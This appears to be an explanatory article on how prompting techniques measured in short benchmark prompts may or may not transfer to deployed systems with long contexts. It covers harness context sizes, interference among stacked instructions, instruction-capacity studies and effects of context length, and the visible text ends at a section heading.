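# Testing prompting techniques in isolation and in the systems where they will run

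## What a prompt test measures and what a deployed system runs

A large language model is a program that generates text in response to input text, called a prompt. Small changes in a prompt can change the answer a lot, so researchers and developers have developed prompting techniques, which are reusable ways of wording or arranging the input. Two such techniques are giving the model a few worked examples and asking it to reason step by step before it answers.

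Researchers mostly test a prompting technique in a short prompt that contains a question, the technique and almost nothing else. Developers then use the technique in products whose prompts also contain pages of standing instructions, descriptions of software tools, documents and earlier conversation. A six-point gain in the short prompt may stay the same in the long one, shrink, disappear or become a loss.

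### A typical isolated test

Prompting techniques are usually tested on a benchmark, a fixed collection of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand in for some phenomenon. One of its examples is GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school mathematics problems. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give a short answer to each word problem, and the metric is exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if it equals the reference answer.

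To test a technique, a researcher runs a benchmark twice on the same model, once with the plain questions and once with the technique added, and compares the scores. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) used this method to test giving the model the whole prompt twice in one input. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, repetition won in 47 of 70 pairings of a benchmark with a model and lost in none. On NameIndex, a task built for the paper, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite went from 21.33% correct to 97.33%. All of these results come from benchmark questions run outside any product.

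### What a deployed product sends

In a product, the user's message is only part of the model's input. The software around the model, called the harness, assembles the rest. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which reads, edits and runs code on a user's behalf. Before the user types anything, the harness has gathered base instructions, definitions of the tools the model may call, rules about which folders it may write to and when it must ask permission, any instructions the user or the project keeps on file, and the current working directory. The user's message goes at the end.

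The model then either answers or requests a tool call, such as a command to display a file. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model gives a final answer, so one user request can lead to dozens of model calls, most with a longer prompt than the one before. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation. The deployed context is everything the model receives in the running product, including the system prompt.

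Models process text in tokens, fragments that average roughly four characters of English. *Explore the context window*, from the AI company Anthropic, lists representative token counts for a session in which a user asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to fix a login bug. The table groups the entries up to the model's message that it has finished.

| Part of the context | Tokens |
|---|---|
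| System prompt | 4,200 |
| The model's saved notes from earlier sessions | 680 |
| Working directory, operating system and similar facts | 280 |
| Names of optional external tools | 120 |
| One-line descriptions of "skills" (instruction files that load on demand) | 450 |
| The user's standing preferences | 320 |
| The project's instruction file | 1,800 |
| **The user's request** | **45** |
| Files and search results | 7,500 |
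| Rules that load along with particular files | 670 |
| The model's own analysis, edits and summary | 2,200 |
| Output from the code formatter and the test run | 1,420 |

That comes to 19,685 tokens, and the user's request is about 0.2% of them. In an isolated test, the request would be nearly the whole prompt.

A deployed system can add thousands of tokens to a short user message. *Claude Code, OpenCode, and π (pi)* (2026) compared three coding agents running the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5, with all add-ons removed. When asked to say hello, Claude Code sent 28,407 tokens, OpenCode 12,374 and pi 2,768. In Claude Code's request, the definitions of 27 tools took up about 18,900 tokens and the system prompt about 6,600. Its description of the tool for running shell commands was 10,637 characters long, compared with 248 in pi, because it includes rules of conduct, among them a list of things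 never to do with a project's version history. A tester who copied only Claude Code's system prompt into an experiment would therefore leave out a large share of its instructions.

Tool definitions for external services add more tokens. Anthropic describes a setup with five connected services, including GitHub and Slack, whose 58 tool definitions take up about 55,000 tokens before the conversation starts. At Anthropic, tool definitions had reached 134,000 tokens before engineers trimmed them.

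All these are starting sizes, and working sessions grow far beyond them. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected about 4,300 Claude Code and Codex sessions from 43 developers. The median call to the model carried about 119,000 tokens of history, added 875 new tokens and produced 214 tokens of output. The median history was 126,180 tokens for Claude Code and 115,584 for Codex, and a tenth of Claude Code's calls carried more than 467,000. The developers came from the researchers' own circle and build research software all day, so a casual user's sessions are probably shorter. Zhu and colleagues also point out that the standard benchmarks for coding agents replay one request in isolation, when in practice it would be one of many in a project.

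Chat products have smaller contexts than coding agents, but still substantial ones. The prompt in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) is about 28,000 characters long, or about 7,000 tokens, and covers product facts, refusals, legal and financial questions, tone, list formatting, users' mental health and much else. Parts of these prompts are very specific, such as the procedure in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) for questions about the dose of a child's over-the-counter medicine.

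The published system prompt is only part of what the model receives. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, asked the chat product to list its tools and got 23 names, with descriptions that Anthropic's published prompts leave out. Months later Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, asked the newer model about a rule he could not find in the published text. It replied that further blocks of instructions follow the core prompt, depending on which features the user has switched on. A model's account of its own context is weak evidence on details, but the rule must have come from somewhere other than the published prompt.

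The API, the interface that lets other programs use the model directly, does not add this text to a researcher's prompts. Anthropic notes in *System prompts* that its updates to the chat prompts do not apply to the API. A researcher who tests a technique "on Claude" through the API therefore tests it without the chat product's instructions, unless they supply them.

### The effect of a technique in a context

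To compare a short test with a long deployed context, one needs a quantity that exists in both. Let C be the context, meaning everything in the prompt apart from the technique and the input in question. Choose a model, a set of inputs and a measure of success, and hold all three fixed. The effect of the technique in context C is then

Δ(C) = (score with the technique in C) − (score without the technique in C).

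An isolated test estimates Δ(test), but a developer wants to know Δ(deployment). The technique transfers if the two have the same sign and roughly the same size. How close they need to be depends on what the technique costs. A technique that doubles the length of every prompt has to keep most of its benefit to be worth the money, while a free one only needs Δ(deployment) to be above zero.

The definition requires the model, inputs and measure to stay fixed. If a researcher measures a technique on mathematics problems and a company measures it on customers' emails, any difference between the two effects may come from the inputs rather than the surrounding prompt.

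People often confuse a change in effect with a level gap, which is a difference in overall score between two settings. In an invented example, two companies each adopt a technique that gained six points in an isolated test, and each then measures it properly in its own product.

| Invented figures | Test, without | Test, with | Δ(test) | Product, without | Product, with | Δ(deployment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
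| Technique A | 70 | 76 | +6 | 60 | 66 | +6 |
| Technique B | 70 | 76 | +6 | 66 | 65 | −1 |

For technique A, scores fell by ten points between test and product, both with and without the technique. Something about the product made the task harder, but the technique helped as much as it did in the test. For technique B, scores without the technique fell by only four points, but the technique no longer helped.

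Suppose each company had looked only at its finished product, with the technique in place. One would see a score of 66 and the other 65, both well below the 76 from the test, and both would probably conclude that the technique had worked less well than expected. The first company would be wrong to remove it. The technique's effect is the difference between the product's scores with and without it, so measuring it requires both scores.

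It also needs enough data. If each score in the table comes from 1,000 separate questions, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is about 2 points for each effect and about 3 points for the gap between two effects. Technique B's effect of −1 in the product is then indistinguishable from zero, so the company has no real evidence that the technique does harm. The effect is seven points lower than in the test, a little over two standard errors, which is fair evidence that the benefit shrank.

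### Four kinds of validity

Internal validity is the degree to which a study supports its own causal claim. In a prompt test, the claim is that the technique produced the difference in scores, rather than something else that varied along with it. External validity is how far a result holds in settings other than the one studied, such as a product that uses the technique.

Ecological validity is how closely a test's materials and conditions match those of real use. It differs from external validity, which is whether the results generalise, but the two are easy to confuse because a realistic test seems more likely to generalise. Technique A's test looked nothing like the product, yet it predicted the effect exactly. Realism is a reason to expect a result to transfer, but only a measurement in the product can confirm that it does.

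Bean and colleagues use "construct validity" to mean the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about the phenomenon of interest. A technique that raises scores on GSM8K has improved answers to grade-school word problems. Saying that it has improved "reasoning" is a further claim, and Bean and colleagues find that claims about GSM8K sometimes go that far.

How often do benchmark tasks resemble real use? Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a correct database query from a plain-language request. Constructed tasks, such as questions about what the characters in a fictional conversation believe, appeared in 40.7%, and 28.5% used nothing else. The rest of the range lies in between: 36.9% used representative tasks like exam-style science questions,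 and 32.3% used partly real ones, for instance real people's shopping requests on a mock website. (The shares overlap because one benchmark can mix several kinds.)

Exact matching was at least part of the scoring in 81.3% of the benchmarks. It works for a word problem with one right answer but is a poor way to score most customer conversations. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review's closest measure of whether results transfer is that 31.2% included a comparison with a more realistic setting.

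These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same paper, their agreement was moderate (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect), and the sample predates the recent wave of benchmarks for agents. A more important limit for prompting is that the categories describe how real the task is, and a real task can still be sent to the model in an otherwise empty prompt. A benchmark of genuine database queries would count among the most realistic in the review even if it never placed 20,000 tokens of instructions and tool definitions before a query. The figures therefore probably overstate how useful benchmarks are as a guide to deployed prompts.

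### What isolated tests are good for

Short tests are still worth running, partly because they are cheap. Zhu and colleagues put the average cost of one request to a coding agent at $1.01 at list prices. At that rate, a thousand requests with a technique and a thousand without it would cost about $2,000, not counting the cost of judging the code. A 200-token question in a short test costs a tenth of a cent to process at $5 per million input tokens, and a script can grade the answer.

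Isolated tests are also repeatable. A researcher can print the entire prompt in a paper, and anyone with access to the same model can run it again. A deployed context is harder to reproduce because parts of it are often secret and developers rewrite the rest. In July 2026, Anthropic announced in *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* that it had cut over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newer models. The context can also change within a session. When a long Claude Code session nears its context limit, the harness replaces the conversation with a summary, and Anthropic warns that rules tied to particular files are summarized along with everything else.

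The best argument for testing a technique in isolation is that it shows what caused a difference. Repeating a prompt also makes it longer, so length alone could explain the gains from repetition. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* tested this by padding prompts with full stops until they were as long as the repeated ones, and scores did not improve. One extra condition was enough to rule out length because the prompts contained only a question and a technique. In a live product, the gains could also come from that week's change in the tool definitions or a different mix of users.

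Some deployed systems are close to an isolated test. For example, a company might sort a million support tickets by sending a model only a two-sentence instruction and the ticket through an API. If its tickets resemble the test inputs, a technique's published effect is a reasonable first guess at its effect in that system.

A test with a short prompt can also miss a technique's benefit. Claude Code, for example, repeats the project's instructions in a reminder beside the user's message so that they don't get buried under the rest of the context. In a 100-token prompt the instructions wouldn't be buried anyway, so an isolated test of such reminders would probably find no effect.

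## How instructions in the same prompt interfere with one another

Any other instruction in a product's prompt can change how well a prompting technique works. Some combinations are impossible to obey, and models tend to get others wrong even though they are possible. Models also have trouble following a long enough list of instructions, even when none of them conflict.

### What happens as instructions pile up

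Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, built a benchmark to measure how instructions in the same prompt interfere with one another. They wrote 24 short instructions of the kind developers put in system prompts, such as using at most 50 words, avoiding the word "however", beginning with "Answer:" or mentioning a year. They tested only the 22 that a program can check. They drew from these at random to make "stacks" of between one and twenty instructions, with 30 stacks of each size, and sent every stack to three models along with ten requests for advice.

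| Instructions in the prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| 16 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.20 |

The figures are follow rates, the share of a prompt's instructions that a response obeys. With five instructions, the three models were level. With sixteen, GPT-5-mini's rate had fallen to less than half of Sonnet's, so a test with five would not have shown the difference. The ranking also depends on the task. Grade-school mathematics gave nearly the same results as advice, but on programming problems with twenty instructions, GPT-5-mini tied with Sonnet at about 0.44 and Gemini came last at 0.34.

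One response from GPT-5-mini shows how the failures come about. The prompt held eight instructions, one of which asked for valid JSON, a text format that other programs can read. The model wrote 29 words of JSON on a single line. That satisfied the JSON rule and the 50-word limit, and the answer also contained the word "therefore" and a year, as two other instructions required. It broke the remaining four:

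- end with a separate line beginning "Summary:"
- start with a title line of at most ten words
- include a markdown heading called "Assumptions"
- write everything in lower case

Anand and Chattaraj blame the JSON instruction for all four failures, but their own list of logically impossible pairs explains only two. A valid JSON answer cannot end in a bare summary line or contain a markdown heading. GPT-5-mini could have avoided the other two failures, because JSON can have a very short first line, containing only an opening brace, and its labels can be in lower case. The model could have obeyed six of the eight instructions. Ignoring the JSON instruction would not have let it obey more, because the capital letter in "Summary:" breaks the lower-case instruction.

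A developer who adds "answer in JSON" to a prompt that already asks for headings gets no error message. The headings just stop appearing.

### How much of the fall was unavoidable

The 22 instructions form 231 pairs, and 15 of those pairs are impossible to satisfy. Nine of these pairs include the JSON instruction. The lower-case rule conflicts with three instructions that require a capital letter, and the rule to wrap the whole answer in a code block conflicts with two that specify its first or last line. The last pair combines a maximum of 50 words with a minimum of 150.

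Anand and Chattaraj did not screen the stacks for contradictions, reasoning that real prompts aren't screened either. But a stack of twenty leaves out only two of the 22 instructions, so every such stack contains at least three pairs of instructions that cannot both be followed. To follow as many of the 22 as possible, a model has to break the JSON, lower-case and code-block instructions and one of the two length rules. Across all possible stacks of twenty, it has to break about 3.5 instructions on average, so the best achievable average score is roughly 0.82. A model that always returns JSON when the prompt asks for it breaks up to nine other instructions and can average only about 0.55.

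Against a ceiling of 0.82, Sonnet's fall from 0.96 to 0.60 looks less severe, since about two-fifths of it was unavoidable. For GPT-5-mini, under a fifth of the fall was unavoidable. Its score of 0.20 is far below even the 0.55 a model could get by always choosing JSON, so most of its fall needs another explanation.

The true ceiling is probably lower than 0.82, because instructions that are compatible in pairs may not be compatible all at once. For example, a 50-word answer has room for a list of assumptions, but hardly for assumptions, reasoning, alternatives, pros, cons and three citations.

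### Measuring interference between two instructions

For the pairs that a model could satisfy, Anand and Chattaraj measure interference with a simple formula:

interaction = P(A and B) − P(A)P(B).

P(A) is the rate at which the model obeys instruction A when A is the only instruction, and P(B) is the same for B. P(A and B) is the rate at which it obeys both when the prompt contains both. If neither instruction affects the other, the joint rate should equal the product of the two separate rates, and the interaction should be zero. A negative interaction means the instructions conflict, and a positive one means they help each other.

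Given each instruction alone, Sonnet, for example, gave exactly three numbered citations 90% of the time and named at least two sources 85% of the time. If the instructions did not interfere, it would satisfy both about 77% of the time, the product of the two rates. With both in the prompt, it did so only 5% of the time, an interaction of −0.71, even though the requests seem compatible. A plausible explanation is that the model adds a list of sources and repeats the citation numbers there, so that it no longer has exactly three.

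Another pair of instructions requires exactly five bullet points and a section listing at least two assumptions. Sonnet followed each instruction every time it was given alone but never followed both together, although two of the five bullets could have been the assumptions. Testing the instructions separately would not have revealed this conflict.

Of the 216 satisfiable pairs, 26 (12%) conflicted significantly on Sonnet. But the 95% interval reported for this share is 4.6% to 11.6%, which excludes that estimate, so the resampling behind the interval must count conflicts somewhat differently. Anand and Chattaraj concede that the exact count depends on the significance rule, and they put more weight on how similar the pattern of conflicts is across models. That evidence is also thin. The rank correlations between models are 0.23 to 0.28, where 1 would mean an identical ordering, and they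 include the 15 impossible pairs, which should rank near the bottom for any model. The map's warning about JSON is reliable, but it is a weak guide to most other pairs.

Adding an instruction to a prompt can also improve compliance with another one. Sonnet had 41 significant conflicts, counting the impossible pairs, and 42 significant synergies. The request for named sources appeared in the most synergies, because an instruction to add a section gives the model a place to put the sources.

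### Conflict or accumulation

GPT-5-mini had the fewest conflicts of the three models (36, compared with 41 for Sonnet and 48 for Gemini), but its follow rate fell the most, so pairwise conflict cannot be the main cause of its drop. Anand and Chattaraj attribute the drop to accumulation, meaning the number of instructions.

Adding instructions to a prompt can reduce the share of responses that follow all of them, even when the instructions don't interfere with one another. Suppose a model obeys each of twenty instructions 96% of the time and none affects any other. The chance of obeying all twenty is 0.96²⁰, or about 0.44, so more than half of the responses break at least one instruction. The mean follow rate is still 0.96, and it would be 0.96 with two hundred instructions. A fall in the mean follow rate as instructions are added shows that they make one another harder to obey.

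Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models with one to twelve instructions per prompt, measuring how often they obeyed each instruction and how often they obeyed all of them. A program first removed self-contradictory combinations, which made up about 98% of those with twelve instructions, a reason to be wary of stacking instructions at random. The instructions were harder than Anand and Chattaraj's (one asks for a sentence that correctly states its own number of words), and models obeyed a lone instruction only about 71% of the time. With eight instructions, they obeyed each one 41% of the time and all eight 5.7% of the time. The strongest model, GPT-5.5, had less than a 50% chance of obeying every instruction when given seven, and twelve of the 15 models fell below 50% at three or fewer.

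Vasileva then looked at whether instructions tend to fail together and found that they mostly don't. The average correlation between two instructions' failures was 0.067. Correlations were strongest between pairs that depend on the same feature of the text. For example, if a model writes the wrong number of sentences, it breaks every rule that involves counting sentences. Vasileva concludes that the collapse in perfect responses comes from accumulation and that pairwise interference contributes little.

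The two studies compare different things, so this result need not contradict the conflict map. Vasileva takes prompts that contain both A and B and checks whether responses that break A also tend to break B. Anand and Chattaraj compare those prompts with prompts that contain only A or only B. Suppose a model obeys A 90% of the time alone but only 50% of the time once B is present, and obeys B 90% of the time either way. If the failures fall at random, they are uncorrelated and Vasileva's measure is zero, but the interaction is 0.45 − 0.81 = −0.36, a strong conflict. Vasileva had also removed the outright contradictions, which are the strongest entries on Anand and Chattaraj's map.

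Vasileva's results do contain evidence that instructions interfere with one another. Each added instruction multiplied the average pass rate for a single instruction by about 0.92, whereas without interference the rate would have stayed near 71%. Pass rates fell quickly for rules that a model must keep track of through the whole response, such as using every word only once, while a ban on a particular word still averaged 90%. Anand and Chattaraj saw a similar pattern, with models still following bans on "however" and on question marks when given many instructions at once.

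Some of the measured decline comes from limits on output length. Many current models write out reasoning before they answer, and more instructions can lead to more reasoning. When Vasileva raised the output limit from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens, Claude 4.7 Opus went from tenth place to second. A tester who sets a low limit may therefore record a failure to follow instructions when the model ran out of space. A product with the same limit would have the same problem, but the remedy is to raise the limit rather than shorten the prompt.

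The number of instructions can matter even when they cannot conflict. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) tested this with meaningless text and a list of independent rules, each of which replaces one word with another. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, could handle only about 37 or 38 rules before its share of correct replacements fell below 95%.

*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) found a similar decline in newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5. Models had to write a short essay while following 10 to 160 rules, most of which required or banned a particular word. The last column below gives the success rate per rule that would produce the observed share of perfect essays if all rules were independent and equally hard.

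| Rules | Essays by Sonnet 5 that obeyed every rule | Implied success rate per rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93.8% | 99.4% |
| 20 | 75.0% | 98.6% |
| 40 | 23.8% | 96.5% |
| 80 | 0% | |

If the first rate had held, about 77% of the essays with 40 rules would have been perfect. The rate fell even though the average rule was getting easier, since the prompt always contained the same five difficult rules and Eliav added only rules about single words. This may be partly because the essay had to stay within a fixed word range, so each additional required word left less room for the others. At 80 rules, no more than 2% of any model's essays were perfect, across all five models.

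How much instructions overlap in the text they apply to seems to matter more than how many there are. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) asked models to draft documents under two kinds of constraints. In one version, each constraint applied to a single section, such as a requirement that the history section be in German, while in the other, every constraint applied to the whole document. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 on the first version and 0.71 on the second, although the second had roughly a tenth as many constraints. No model scored above 0.85 on the second version.

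Goldstein and colleagues also kept the constraints on one section fixed while adding more elsewhere in the document. Each addition lowered the score on the original section by about 0.4% for Claude Opus 4.8, about 1.5% for GPT-5.5 and 5.5% for the much smaller GPT-5 nano. Constraints on other parts of the output therefore do little harm with strong models.

Many of the rules in a long system prompt apply only to certain requests. A procedure for questions about children's medicine, for example, has no bearing on an answer about spreadsheets. Counting all the rules therefore probably overstates how much they interfere with one another in any one response. The number of rules that apply to the same piece of text is a better guide.

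### How many instructions a model can follow

*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models by asking them to write a business report containing up to 500 specified words, each counted as one instruction. When the list had 500 words, the best model included 68% of them. Kutomanov describes three patterns of decline. Some reasoning models were almost flawless up to a threshold and then dropped, other models declined linearly, and the weakest lost most of their accuracy early.

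Those numbers are out of date. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, a post from a company that sells monitoring tools for AI systems, describes a rerun of the test in 2026. The newer models included all 500 words, so Arize lengthened the list. GPT-5.5 stayed at 99% up to 5,000 words, apart from one dip. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half of a 5,000-word list, and DeepSeek V4 Pro began to miss words at around 750. The models also failed in new ways. GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway and wrote that the request was impractical, and Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its output on reasoning and returned little or no report.

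Arize concludes that developers can now write instruction files with around 2,000 instructions. The evidence for this is weak because including a word is about the easiest instruction to follow. A required word can go in any sentence and seldom interferes with another. GPT-5.5 included 99% of 5,000 words, but it failed more than half the time to satisfy seven of Vasileva's instructions at once. The results differ partly because Vasileva's instructions constrain the same sentences, and partly because Vasileva counted perfect responses while Arize measured the share of words included. At 99% per word, the chance of including all of even 500 words would be below 1%.

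The difficulty of the individual instructions also matters. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports how often GPT-4o obeyed each of 15 instructions when given one at a time. The model always added a title or avoided commas when asked, but it hit a specified character count only 62% of the time. Two prompts with ten instructions each can therefore have very different chances of success even if the instructions don't interfere with one another.

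No single number of instructions is safe, and real prompts are harder to follow than word lists. AgentIF, a 2025 benchmark that Kutomanov describes, uses system prompts from real agent applications, which include conditional rules and tool descriptions. The best model fully obeyed fewer than 30% of these prompts.

### Repairing a crowded prompt

Anand and Chattaraj also tested a remedy. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite each stack once, before use. The rewriting prompt told it to group the instructions by category, merge any that overlapped and add a note on which should win wherever two conflicted. The result was a numbered checklist that ended with a reminder to verify every item. To find out whether the rewriting itself made the difference, they compared it with two controls, one that only made the prompt longer and one that only sorted the instructions by category. These are the follow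 rates with twenty instructions, from a separate sample of stacks:

| Version of the prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Rewritten | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Only lengthened | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Only sorted | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

Averaged over stacks of eight to twenty instructions, rewriting raised GPT-5-mini's score by 11.0 points and Gemini's by 3.3. Sonnet's score fell by 1.2 points, which is indistinguishable from no change. GPT-5-mini's gain was less than half the typical variation in its scores (an effect size of 0.43, where Anand and Chattaraj had predicted at least 0.5). Even after rewriting, GPT-5-mini broke two-thirds of the instructions in the largest stacks.

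To explain why the weaker models benefited more, Anand and Chattaraj suggest that a strong model already groups the rules and settles their priorities as it reads, so a checklist adds nothing new. For a weak model, the priority notes may be the most useful part of the checklist. If a model drops the JSON format, for instance, up to nine other instructions become possible to follow again.

The explanation fits GPT-5-mini better than Sonnet. Merely sorting the instructions lowered Sonnet's score by 13 points, which should not happen to a model that sorts them for itself. Anand and Chattaraj also report a correlation of −0.85 between nine models' original scores and their gains from rewriting. Some of that correlation is an artefact, because the gain is the rewritten score minus the original one, so a model that scores low by bad luck on the original prompt will appear to gain more. Anand and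 Chattaraj did not compare the rewritten prompts with ones written by a competent person, which is the comparison most developers would care about.

The effect of rewriting, which is itself a prompting technique, depended on how many instructions the prompt contained. GPT-5-mini's gain reached ten points only with twelve or more instructions, so a test with just a couple could easily have missed the benefit.

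Another remedy is to repair the response after the model has written it. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, did this and raised the rate at which models followed instructions by up to 7 points with two instructions and up to 4 with ten. They also developed a score for the conflict among a prompt's instructions and found that it explains an important part of the decline in instruction following as prompts grow. When Vasileva let three models correct their own answers, the models could handle at most one or two more instructions before the chance of a perfect response fell below one half. Five fresh attempts at each prompt helped about as much. They achieved only about two-fifths of the improvement that independent attempts would have produced, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes.

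The popular technique of asking the model to plan before it writes made no consistent difference in Vasileva's tests. The control prompt had the same token budget but didn't ask for a plan. GPT-5.5 did slightly worse when asked to plan.

### Combining prompting techniques

Nearly all of these studies measure whether a model obeys its instructions. But developers usually add a technique to get better answers, and an unrelated instruction can interfere with that too. Kutomanov cites a 2026 experiment by Mittal that combined rules about the form of an answer with tasks such as arithmetic problems. One such rule reduced one model's accuracy on GSM8K from 93% to 27%.

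Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Prompt Programming on Function-Level Code Generation*, tested directly whether the benefits of several techniques add up. They gave three models 221 programming tasks, each of which asks for one Python function, and tried five additions to the prompt:

- two examples of an input and the correct output
- a request to think step by step
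- a persona, here a developer who follows good practice
- the function's signature, a line of code with its name and inputs
- a list of the software packages available

The researchers tested all 32 combinations of the five additions (a factorial design). GPT-4o got the fewest functions correct, 47.1%, with the step-by-step request alone, and the most, 57.5%, with the signature and the examples. Using all five additions did worse than using those two. Only the signature and the examples had a statistically significant benefit, and the examples did not have one on Mistral's model. The models tested date from 2024. Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026), in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, have since repeated part of the study to compare successive versions of several models.

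Khojah and colleagues also found a case where a technique's effect may have reversed. The step-by-step request and the package list gave the worst results when each was used alone, but adding them to a signature gave marginally better results than the signature alone. With 221 tasks, the standard error of a single score is about three points, so the reversal could easily be chance. Developers still have to worry about this pattern, because anyone who tested either addition in a bare prompt would have had reason to leave it out.

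The persona led to slightly cleaner code but slightly fewer correct functions, while the signature and the examples led to more correct functions but more complicated code. Combining the persona with the signature or the examples usually improved neither correctness nor quality.

The signature and the examples both show what types of data the function receives and returns, so adding one helps less when the prompt already contains the other. This happens even when the instructions don't conflict. A technique that works by supplying information will add little in a product whose system prompt, tool definitions or documents already supply it, so an isolated test will overstate its benefit there.

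## How length, position and earlier conversation change an instruction's effect

Even when a developer copies an instruction word for word from a test prompt into a product, the instruction sits among far more text there, may appear in a different part of the context, and often comes after a long conversation.

Most studies of these differences measure only how far the score drops when text is added or a task is spread over several messages. To show that an instruction's effect has changed, a study would also have to compare the drop with the instruction to the drop without it.

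### Why unrelated text can weaken an instruction

A model produces text one token at a time, weighing the earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention. Attention has many parallel units, called heads, and in each head the weights add up to one. A 20-token instruction shares that total with 80 other tokens in a short test prompt and with 20,000 in a product, so it may get less weight in the product. Researchers call this attention dilution. It isn't inevitable, because a head can put nearly all its weight on a few relevant tokens, however many others there are.

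Unrelated text can also pull a model away from the right answer. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) traces this to attention heads in a model's later layers, which attend to the irrelevant text while the correct answer's score falls. The full drop occurred by about 50 tokens of irrelevant text, and extending the text to 300 tokens did no further harm. The text did about as much harm after the question or in the middle of it as before it. Because the harm stopped growing with length, dilution can't be the whole explanation, and the content of the added text must matter too. The experiments measured correct answers rather than obedience to instructions, which unrelated text may affect differently.

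### Tests that add length

The best-known test of length is Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025). Chroma makes software that finds relevant passages for models to read, so it has an interest in the result. Its researchers planted one sentence among essays or scientific papers and asked a question that the sentence answered. They varied the length of the surrounding text but kept the sentence and question the same. Across 18 models, accuracy fell as the text grew, and it fell faster when the question was less similar in meaning to the planted sentence.

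Sentences that almost answered the question lowered the models' accuracy. When the question was about the best writing advice from a college classmate, adding one sentence about a professor's advice reduced accuracy, and adding four such sentences reduced it further. More surprisingly, the models did better when the surrounding sentences were in random order than when the essays were intact. Chroma does not explain the mechanism.

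In a more realistic test, the models answered 306 questions about a user's past chats. One version of the prompt held only the relevant passages, about 300 tokens, and the other held the whole history, about 113,000 tokens. Every model did better with the short version. The Claude models had the largest gap, mostly because they declined to answer when unsure. The long version is also a harder task, because the model has to find the relevant passages. Chroma did not test any instruction with and without the extra text, so all these results show differences in performance, not in an instruction's effect.

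Newer models can handle more text. Eliav, who ran the rule-counting experiment above, also tested recall with an encyclopedia of 8,780 fictional entities, so that no model could know the answers from training. Recall stayed close to perfect up to somewhere between 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, then dropped sharply. Near their limits, models mostly refused to answer, and they never made up an entry.

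That drop is a level gap, but Eliav's experiment also contains a changed effect. It presented the same facts as bulleted lists, plain lines, prose or tables, and the choice of format is a prompting technique. In short contexts, format could make little difference because recall was already near its ceiling. At 128,000 tokens, one model's best and worst formats were 48 percentage points apart. A developer who compared formats at 2,000 tokens would have found no reason to prefer any of them. There is also no safe default, because the best format for one combination of model and length was the worst for another.

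The cleanest recent test of length uses text that contains no information at all. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, placed 10,000 tokens of made-up words before benchmark questions. They asked each question 20 times without the filler and 20 times with it, to estimate how the filler changed the chance of a correct answer. They switched reasoning off where they could and otherwise set it to the minimum. These are the results on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions:

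| Model | Accuracy without filler (%) | Average change (points) | Average size of change, up or down | Average loss on the worst-hit tenth of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7 | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

The filler barely changes the strongest models' average accuracy, but it helps on some questions and hurts on others. Picking out the worst-hit tenth of questions after the fact exaggerates their losses, so the last two columns exclude an estimate of the part due to chance. The affected questions also differ from model to model, and the average correlation between models is zero on this benchmark.

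The effect of short filler poorly predicts the effect of long filler. Ten tokens of made-up words changed some answers, but for GPT-5.4 the changes on individual questions had a correlation of only 0.08 with those caused by 10,000 tokens. A tester who adds a paragraph of padding to make a prompt realistic will find some fragile questions, but mostly not the ones that long filler affects.

These are also level gaps, but one part of the study bears on a technique. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to reason step by step, the average size of the change caused by filler fell from 4.3 points to 1.3, and the loss on the worst-hit tenth fell from 19.7 to 6.4. The filler must therefore have changed the effect of the step-by-step request by roughly 3 points or more on a typical question, in one direction or the other. These changes may largely cancel out in the average, but on the questions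 that filler hurts most, asking for steps probably helps more in a long prompt than in a short one.

A small amount of built-in reasoning helped GPT-5.4 similarly. Products that leave reasoning on should therefore have less of this instability than the table shows, though even high reasoning effort did not remove it.

### The same instruction in different places

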